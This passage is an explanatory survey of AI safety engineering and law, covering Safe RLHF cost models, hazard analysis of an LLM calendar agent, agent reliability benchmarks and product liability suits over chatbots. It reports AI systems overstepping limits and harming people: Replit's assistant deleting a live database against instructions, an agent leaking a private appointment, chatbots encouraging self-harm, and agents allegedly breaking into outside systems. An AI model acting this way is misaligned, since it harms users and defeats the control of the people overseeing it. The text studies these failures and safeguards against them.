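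*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harm, using a labelling method from the *BeaverTails* dataset (2023). Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, self-harm, terrorism, adult content, animal abuse and "controversial topics, politics". They labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Then they ranked answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives each answer a score above zero if it looks harmful and below zero if it looks harmless.

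Dai and colleagues wanted a cost of zero or less for every answer. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they settled for a limit on the average:

maximise average reward subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d is a safety margin rather than the limit itself. Otherwise the problem is the same as the delivery robot's, and the researchers solved it the same way, with a penalty weight λ that rises and falls during training. After three rounds, the share of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model, that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the test prompts. None of the seven fixed values of λ they tried, between 0.01 and 100, balanced helpfulness and harm as well.

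The equation stayed almost the same when it was applied to chatbots, but the meaning of "cost" changed. A robot's cost stands for damage that somebody can inspect, while a chatbot's cost is a prediction of how annotators would label a piece of text. Those annotators had an agreement rate of 66.53% on safety, and the cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched their safety labels 85.83% of the time. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) then used the prediction to define safety, counting an answer to a prompt as safe if and only if its cost is zero or less.

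The size of the score is also hard to interpret as an amount of harm. Dai and colleagues fitted it so that, for two answers A and B to the same prompt,

probability that annotators rank A as more harmful = 1 / (1 + e^−(cost of A − cost of B))

A gap of 3 therefore means that annotators would pick A about 95% of the time, not that A would do three units more damage. Because annotators ranked only answers to the same prompt, none compared an insult with a working recipe for nerve gas. Both could score high because everybody recognises them as harmful. Averaging such scores therefore doesn't give likelihood times severity in the engineers' sense.

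Negative scores cause a further problem in Safe RLHF, because harmless answers score below zero and can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers at −5 and one at +40 average −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. The robot's harmless rounds score zero, so they can't make up for a collision.

Later work has tightened the constraint and mostly kept the learned cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended Safe RLHF to models that also take images. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objected that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaced the limit with one that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

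*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses rare disasters. Its method compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model, and can give extra weight to the worst answers. With conditional value at risk as the weighting, 97% of answers were rated safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. But these ratings came from the same cost model that had guided the training. When an independent AI judge compared answers to a separate set of hostile prompts, this version beat Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and lost in 24.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The best weighting won 30.4% and lost 20.7%. The method therefore seems to help, but by less than the cost model's ratings suggest. It also treats the answers that the cost model scores highest as the worst, and these may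 not be the ones that would hurt the most people.

### Harms that nobody priced

Suppose the delivery robot learns to wait in front of a fire door, where nobody bumps into it. Its designers penalized collisions but forgot about fire doors, so it gets no penalty for waiting there. A stricter limit, a better-chosen penalty or a measure of the worst 0.1% of rounds would not help, because all of them count only the harms the designers listed. They could even make things worse, since a larger penalty for collisions makes the doorway more attractive. The vase that the cleaning robot knocks over in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) is an example of the same kind of harm.

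A system can be robust and behave well under distribution shift and still cause harm, because both properties are defined against an answer or a measure that somebody chose beforehand. For example, a face-recognition system that correctly identifies a person under every permitted perturbation is perfectly robust, even if a stalker is using it to identify a victim.

In Safe RLHF, the costs are limited to the 14 categories and whatever annotators can recognise in a single question and answer. If the hospital's assistant orders ten times too much insulin, the text of the order looks as harmless as that of a correct one. If it copies its access keys to another machine, there may be no answer to label. Kushwaha and colleagues treat choosing the right objective as a separate problem that complements safe reinforcement learning. The designers can add a cost for blocked fire doors once one of them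 thinks of it, but the algorithm does not identify missing costs.

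## Is a reliable AI system a safe one?

A system can meet its specification and still injure someone. A robot might block a fire door while working as specified, just as a hospital's standard adult dose can harm some patients. Engineers have methods for identifying such hazards in advance.

### Leveson's distinction

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues that neither reliability nor safety implies the other, and that improving one can make the other worse. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Her definition of safety is stricter than freedom from unacceptable risk, but the argument works with either.

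The main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. According to the accepted explanation, the landing legs unfolded during the descent and their sensors sent a brief false signal, which was normal for that design. The software engineers had been told to treat such a signal as touchdown, so the program shut off the descent engines. According to slides by Thomas (2015), the lander was about 40 metres up at the time and hit the ground at 50 miles per hour. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the mistake lay in how the designers had combined them.

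When the United States developed its Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and safety was nobody's specific job, according to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a similar problem in an AI system in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The technician takes the wrong action, though no single component appears to have failed.

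A system can also be unreliable but safe, like a train that halts whenever its signalling equipment breaks. Sometimes reliability and safety conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but does more damage when it does, because the pressure inside is higher. Even a part added for safety can cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

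Leveson argues that even a system that is reliable as a whole, not just in its parts, can be unsafe. Her example is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. Adding "leak nothing" to the plant's specification would make every leak a reliability failure. Pan and colleagues do something similar for AI by counting privacy breaches and unauthorised actions as failures. If a specification were complete, reliability and safety would largely coincide. But people write specifications to cover the dangers they have thought of, and they can miss others, as they did with the lander's legs.

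### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the search for dangers that the specification leaves out. The older methods date from the 1940s and are designed to find parts that could break. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers go through the parts and work out how each could fail and what would follow. To build a fault tree, they start from an accident and work back to the failures that could produce it. Neither method is well suited to analyzing a lander accident in which nothing broke.

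Leveson and Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps, and *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows what they involve. An AI agent, meaning a model that can act through software tools, resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It can list events, change them and send email. When the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease and the appointment clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues.

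1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts ask who is affected and what those people value. The user values privacy, so one loss is the exposure of private information, and the hazard is an email that contains some.
2. **Control diagram.** They draw who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The user instructs the agent, the agent controls the calendar and the email, and the calendar returns its events.
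3. **Unsafe control actions.** They look for actions that are dangerous in some context. Sending an email is harmless in general, but not when it includes details of an event the recipient isn't attending. Omitting an action can be unsafe too, as when the agent moves a meeting and tells nobody.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out how each unsafe action could come about. To find the clash, the agent had to read every event, so the private title was in front of the model when it wrote the email.

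Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements from this analysis into rules for a separate program that would inspect every tool call. An email must leave out anything private to people other than its recipient, and every change to an event must trigger one email to each attendee. They tested the idea in a mathematical model of the agent. The analysis tool quickly found ways to leak private data when the rules were absent, but found none among the sequences it searched when they were applied. The agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. The guarantee depends on correct labels for what is private, and the researchers had not yet built the program.

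A more common safeguard is a second AI model that reads outgoing emails and blocks suspicious ones. Doshi and colleagues object that this only improves reliability. The second model may not flag an appointment's title as sensitive, and an attacker who keeps trying needs to succeed only once.

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to image generators used by artists, an automatic insulin dispenser and a system that predicts sepsis in premature babies. They could still use its steps but had to adapt them. People agree that a plane crash is a loss, but they dispute what counts as harm from a generated image.

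### Functional safety standards

Once engineers have found a hazard, the best response is to design it out. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, treats this as more important than any added protection. If engineers can't remove the hazard, they add a safety function, a mechanism that keeps one particular risk at an accepted level. The hospital's dose ceiling is a safety function. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such mechanisms working correctly. *What is IEC 61508?* calls IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable systems, the benchmark for functional safety. Fearnley and Habli list ISO 26262, for cars, among the standards derived from IEC 61508.

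The standard has four safety integrity levels, and the greater the risk, the higher the level a safety function must reach. *IEC 61508 SIL Levels* gives the permitted chance of failure each time the function is needed:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | If needed once a year, one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 years |
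| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

So safety engineers require reliability where a hazard analysis has shown that someone's safety depends on it. The required level of reliability applies to the dose ceiling, while the assistant behind it can be much less reliable.

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before the boom in deep learning, and IEC's draft of the third edition (2025) gave a planned publication date of September 2026. Guidance on AI has been published separately. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment run by AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The hospital's ceiling is of the second kind, which is probably the easiest to defend because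 an engineer can test the ceiling without understanding the model. BSI, the British standards body, says a fuller specification with the same scope is on the way, though its volume of worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. For road vehicles, ISO (2024) published a document on applying ISO 26262 to AI.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, developers bring the hazard analysis and the test results together to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A bare version for the hospital might run:

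- **Claim:** the assistant is acceptably safe for ordering adults' medicines on this ward, with the dose ceiling switched on and a pharmacist checking every order.
- **Argument:** the hazard analysis found these hazards, and for each one the design removes it or a safeguard makes the risk tolerable.
- **Evidence:** for overdoses, tests of the ceiling and a trial in which pharmacists caught 19 of 20 wrong doses.

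The argument has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, for instance why pharmacists would do as well on a busy night as they did in the trial. Feakins and colleagues criticise a framework for frontier AI that rests the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly on evidence, without such an argument. Without a real argument, a safety case becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

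Their larger complaint is that AI developers start the safety case too late. In older industries, engineers start it when development starts and revise it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly write theirs to cover the decision to release a finished model, and rely on tests that found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft's safety comes from decisions made throughout its design rather than from test flights without a crash.

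That comparison is somewhat unfair to AI developers, who can't design a model's abilities one by one as an engineer designs a wing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume clear system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, while a model's capabilities emerge unpredictably from training. Developers can still make some decisions early, such as changing the training to limit what a model knows about weapons, and Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to cover such choices.

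### Systems without a fixed purpose

Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. All three are hard to provide for general-purpose models. Whether a vivid description of a poisoning is a failure depends on whether the user is writing a novel or planning to poison someone. The conditions of use include nearly anything people can type. Developers also often change the model, its instructions or its tools, and any of these changes can invalidate earlier tests.

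Redundancy is also weaker. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Two checkers that each miss one error in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss one in 100.

Doshi and colleagues respond by considering only agents with one task, because nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. The hospital can do the same and write a safety case for its ward. The developer can supply evidence about the model but can't write a safety case for every customer. This approach works less well for dangers that don't depend on one setting, such as a model giving help with a pathogen wherever someone asks for it.

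### How reliable are current systems?

Ordinary benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds, usually from one attempt per task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research and reasoning tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

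One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds at a task five times out of five scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails all five times. An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores only 0.04. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores. One might always solve the same 60% of tasks, so its owner can avoid giving it the rest, while the other might fail at any task.

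Over those two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on the research tasks. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when the same request was worded differently.

Rabanser and colleagues scored safety separately, by how often an agent broke rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how badly:

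safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

The newest models broke the rules much less often, though their consistency had barely improved. This is modest evidence that safety and reliability can change separately in practice as well as in Leveson's examples. The results come from two benchmarks, and another AI model judged the violations. The safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness as the delivery robot's damage budget. For a similar reason, the researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score.

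Newer models are still inconsistent on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts formed 136 groups, each with a seed question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. All five scored 100% when given several chances, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

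Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it uses only seed questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam does not measure how much harm an error would do. Miscounting mugs is harmless, but the same mistake on a scanned medicine chart could be serious.

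### Does reliability belong in AI safety?

The case for counting reliability as part of safety is strongest where no person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Protections against catastrophe also need to be reliable. A model that refuses to help with a pathogen 99 times in 100 will help somebody who asks a few hundred times, and a shutdown mechanism is useful only if it works when needed.

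The objection is that reliability helps a system achieve harmful goals as well as good ones. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. Reliability also helps malicious users. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, any error ruins it, and the attacker can't spot errors. If an AI assistant gets each step right 95% of the time, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time. At 99.5%, it succeeds about 78% of the time. In a hospital, the same improvement would cut the assistant's errors to a tenth.

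Attackers and hospitals often need different kinds of reliability. Someone trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again, so one success in several attempts is enough. A hospital needs every order to be right. Making a model more consistent therefore helps the hospital much more than it helps this attacker. It helps an attacker more when failures are slow, expensive or hard to diagnose, as they would be for a novice trying to grow a pathogen. In that case, the hospital's patients still benefit from a more accurate assistant, but the developer also has to make the assistant's refusals more reliable.

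## What does product safety law require of AI?

Under product safety law, regulators try to keep dangerous goods off the market, and courts make companies pay when a defective product injures somebody. Both need a test they can use to decide whether a particular product is safe, and a product can meet a specification and still fail that test.

### Safe products in the European Union

*Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, allows businesses to supply consumers only with safe products. A product is safe if its normal or reasonably foreseeable use presents no risk, or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Those risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for people's health and safety. Any other product is legally a "dangerous product". As is usual in engineering, risk means the probability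 of harm combined with its severity.

An assessor has to consider who will use the product, especially children, older people and people with disabilities. This includes children who are likely to be attracted by the product's appearance, even if it wasn't designed for them. Where relevant, the assessor also considers protection against attackers and the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". Manufacturers must analyse the risks before they sell the product, and keep the technical file for ten years.

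Under product safety law, a product does not count as dangerous merely because a safer one exists. This is more lenient than the engineers' guidance, under which better technology is a reason to review what level of risk is tolerable.

The Regulation covers items that consumers use or are likely to use. It therefore mostly does not cover the hospital's assistant when doctors order medicines, but could cover it when patients chat with the assistant on their phones. Even then, coverage is uncertain, because the definition of a product refers to "any item" and does not mention software.

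### Safety components in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "safety" to sort AI systems. Those it classes as high-risk need risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation and human oversight. One way for a system to become high-risk is to meet two conditions:

1. The system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, or is itself such a product.
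2. Those laws require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The first criterion resembles the engineers' safety function, like the hospital's dose ceiling. The second is much wider, because it can include a component that nobody installed for safety.

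Legislators wanted to narrow the category. The European Parliament's summary describes the new definition as aimed only at systems likely to harm people or property. The definition excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control. However, systems whose failure would endanger health and safety are still covered, which removes much of that exclusion. The hospital bought its assistant to save doctors' time, which sounds like efficiency, but an error that led to a tenfold dose of insulin could kill a patient. If the assistant falls under medical device law and needs outside assessment, it would probably still be high-risk.

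The same amendment delayed the duties because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. The duties will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027. The amendment also moved machinery to a separate list, where requirements come mainly from machinery legislation.

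The amendment made the Act stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Legislators have applied two standard ideas in product safety, foreseeable misuse and adequate safeguards, to content that trust and safety teams usually deal with. They suggest training a model to refuse as one safeguard.

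### Defects under the Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, people injured by a product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Software given away free is also covered if the company supplies it commercially.

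A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or that the law requires. The standard is the safety that the public at large may expect, not what the victim hoped for or the manufacturer specified. Fitness for use is explicitly not the test. An assistant that reliably orders the standard adult dose for frail patients could therefore work exactly as its makers intended and still be defective.

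Courts also consider reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. Listing every conceivable side effect does not make a defective product safe. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Victims usually struggle to prove their case because the evidence is on the company's computers. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence it must disclose, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Breaking a rule in the AI Act could therefore help a victim win compensation. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage, and doesn't have to explain how the AI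 works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

The company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, though member states may remove that defence. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. A developer would find it hard to argue in late 2026 that nobody could have discovered a chatbot's tendency to agree with a distressed user, because researchers and journalists have described it often.

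The Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The published text had set the start a day later, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must write the Directive into national law by the same date, 9 December. A directive, unlike a regulation, works through national legislation, so in a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Judges there must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

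Older products stay under the 1985 rules. However, an AI system counts as newly on the market if an update or continued learning substantially modifies it, so a chatbot from 2025 could later come under the new rules.

### Design defects and warnings in the United States

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and judges developed most of it. One of the two kinds of claim that matter most for chatbots is the design defect claim, in which the plaintiff argues that the product's design is dangerous, so every copy has the same fault. California courts use two tests for design defects. A design fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. It fails the second if it caused the injury and the company can't prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

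Many other US states expect the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. For a chatbot, this might be one that ends a conversation about self-harm and directs the user to a crisis line. In the EU, the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew or could have known about a danger that ordinary users would not recognise, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury. Both kinds of claim can succeed without proof of carelessness, but usually only if a product caused the harm, rather than a service or an idea. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that calling a chatbot a product brings in a well-developed body of law, which some consider "highly punitive".

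In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges held that the ideas in a book were not a product, but they accepted that an aeronautical chart could be one because pilots use it as a tool. A chatbot resembles both, since it produces sentences and is also a machine with settings that its makers chose.

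### From *Garcia* to the coordinated cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of how product liability law applies to AI chatbots. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with a character on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case is unlikely to produce an appeal ruling.

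In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the boy had broken its terms of use. More suits followed, and a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases concern the model GPT-4o and come from several California counties.

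Coordination puts the cases before one court for the stages before trial, but it does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Even a ruling that lets a claim proceed decides little. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, an earlier dispute about Uber's app, McLaughlin (2023) accepted that the plaintiffs could begin a strict liability claim by alleging that the app was a product. They would have to prove it later. McLaughlin also cited the rule that a trial court's written decisions set no precedent.

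Plaintiffs may not need to prove that AI is a product, because negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, applies to services as well. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should treat social media features as products, and says courts are still undecided. It also reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users.

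*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how the litigation grew again in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, joining Florida, which had sued in June. Four individuals or families also sued in San Francisco that day, one of them over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

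The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. Their evidence mixes several senses of "safe". They cite the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that the company claimed for its app, and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. The pledge is probably OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to work on controlling superintelligent AI. Keeping that promise would have done little to make the app suitable for a 13-year-old, but breaking it may still be relevant to whether the company's statements about safety were honest.

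Legislators could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective design and missing warnings. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, stops companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but leaves courts to decide whether AI is a product.

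### A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a company sells an app in which a chatbot plays a close friend. The app runs on another developer's model, and the chatbot's makers tuned it to be agreeable and to keep conversations going. A lonely 15-year-old talks to it every night for months. When she mentions wanting to hurt herself, the chatbot encourages her. She injures herself and needs months of psychiatric treatment.

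Before the injury, the AI Act's safety-component test would probably not have affected the app, because it isn't part of a lift, a toy or any other regulated product. Put the same chatbot inside a talking bear and it might qualify. (Several governments have also passed laws specifically on companion chatbots and children.)

**Is it a product?** In the EU, the app is a product because it is software. The company could argue that the girl's complaint is about the chatbot's words, which are "information" and so not a product under the Directive. But the Directive's examples of information are media files, e-books and source code, which are the same for every reader. The chatbot composed its replies for her, in a style its makers had trained it to use. An EU court would probably treat this as harm caused by the software's operation, though this is a prediction. In the US, her lawyers would do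 best to follow *Garcia* and challenge the app's design: its lack of age checks, its simulated affection and its failure to stop.

The public may well expect a companion app not to urge a child to injure herself. In the EU, terms that restrict the app to adults would not help the company much if it could foresee that teenagers would use it. A notice that the character is fictional would not help much either. The case is harder if the app responds badly in only one of ten million conversations about self-injury. Engineers might call that risk tolerable, but the Directive sets no acceptable failure rate, so a judge would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect perfection.

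Her physical injury counts as damage, and so does psychological harm if it is medically recognised and affects her general state of health. That excludes ordinary sadness and probably a strong attachment to the app that no doctor would diagnose. Her parents could claim for their own losses only if national law lets indirect victims do so. The company will probably argue that she was already unwell and would have hurt herself anyway. In Europe she could ask the court to presume the causal link, while in California she would have to show that the app was a substantial factor in her harm.

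**Who is liable?** The app's maker is liable as the manufacturer. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the app defective, and the claimant could then claim the full amount from either company. The developer would not be liable if the fault lay in the app's design or in the app maker's instructions, such as an order never to step out of character. If volunteers had released the model free of charge and outside any business, only the app's maker would be liable. In the EU, neither company can use its terms of service to exclude liability to the claimant. In *Garcia*, the judge similarly let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component.

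### Harms that fit product law badly

People who never used the product can sue. The Directive gives "any natural person" injured by a defective product a right to compensation, and California law also protects bystanders. The coordinating court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, a suit on behalf of a woman killed by her son, who had allegedly become delusional with ChatGPT's encouragement. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a similar claim that ChatGPT helped a North Carolina woman plan her husband's murder.

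However, the tests work poorly for such victims. Consumer expectations are the user's, not the victim's, and a warning on the screen doesn't protect anyone from a user who means harm. When a woman sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the EU, another person's crime doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective. A model that gives the same accurate chemistry lessons to a student and a poisoner may not be defective.

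A more serious gap is harm that can't be traced to individual victims. Suppose 10,000 patients take a blood thinner, and 2% normally suffer a serious bleed. The hospital's AI assistant chooses slightly worse doses and raises the rate to 2.2%. It causes 20 of the 220 bleeds, but each patient who bled can show only a 9% chance that the assistant caused theirs. Any of them who sued would probably lose, even under the EU's relaxed standard of proof, unless something in their own records pointed to the assistant. A regulator looking at the whole hospital could act on the same figures.

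Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability under the Directive on their own, though other laws may provide compensation. If the assistant emails the ward's patient list to an attacker, the patients have no claim under the Directive for the leak alone. The Directive covers roughly the same harms as the older engineering tradition, and a much narrower range than the British government's paper for the Bletchley summit lists.

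Compensation works less well for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. Imagine a developer with assets of €100 billion and a one in 1,000 chance of causing €10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €10 billion, but the developer's expected payout is at most €100 million. Society would benefit from a €1 billion safeguard that removed the danger, but a company that considered only its liability wouldn't buy it. EU countries aren't allowed to cap what a manufacturer owes, but bankruptcy limits what it pays in practice. A catastrophe that killed nearly everyone might not lead to any claims at all.

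The Directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions where these apply, and those conventions require operators to hold insurance or other financial security. The AI Act handles large-scale risks from the most capable models through duties on their developers, which are separate from its test for safety components.

Some American groups are trying to use consumer law before a disaster happens. In November 2026 four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco over incidents in which AI agents allegedly broke into outside computer systems without human direction. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against the companies instead of compensation. But private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law must show that they have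 already lost money or property.

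## How do online safety rules and AI safety collide?

Online safety law makes online companies look for harm in advance, whereas product liability suits usually begin after a product has hurt somebody. It does this mostly by turning the ordinary work of trust and safety teams into legal duties. Legislators wrote those duties for content that people share with each other, and are now trying to fit them to chatbots. Some of the same legislatures have also passed or proposed rules about catastrophic risk, and call those "safety" too.

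### What trust and safety teams do

Policy staff first write the rules for what users may post. The rules have to be specific enough for thousands of reviewers to apply consistently, so even "no nudity" needs exceptions for breastfeeding, medical pictures and paintings.

Software then searches for posts that break the rules. To find known images of child sexual abuse, it computes a numerical fingerprint, called a hash, for each uploaded picture and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have confirmed. A match is strong evidence, but this method can't find pictures that nobody has catalogued, and image generators can produce new ones without limit. For new material, companies use classifiers, models that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule.

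Classifiers make too many mistakes to work alone. Suppose users upload 10 million pictures a day and 1,000 of them break a rule. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 950 pictures correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Human reviewers therefore check many of the flagged posts, as well as posts that users report. They can remove a post, limit who sees it or suspend the account, and a user who disagrees can appeal. Child protection has stricter procedures. In the United States, for example, companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to the police.

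### From company practice to legal duty

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 made much of this compulsory. Companies must have systems to protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from other harmful content, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Woodhouse, 2026). The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those on children's safety that July. Ofcom, which also regulates broadcasting and telephones, enforces the Act and publishes codes of practice.

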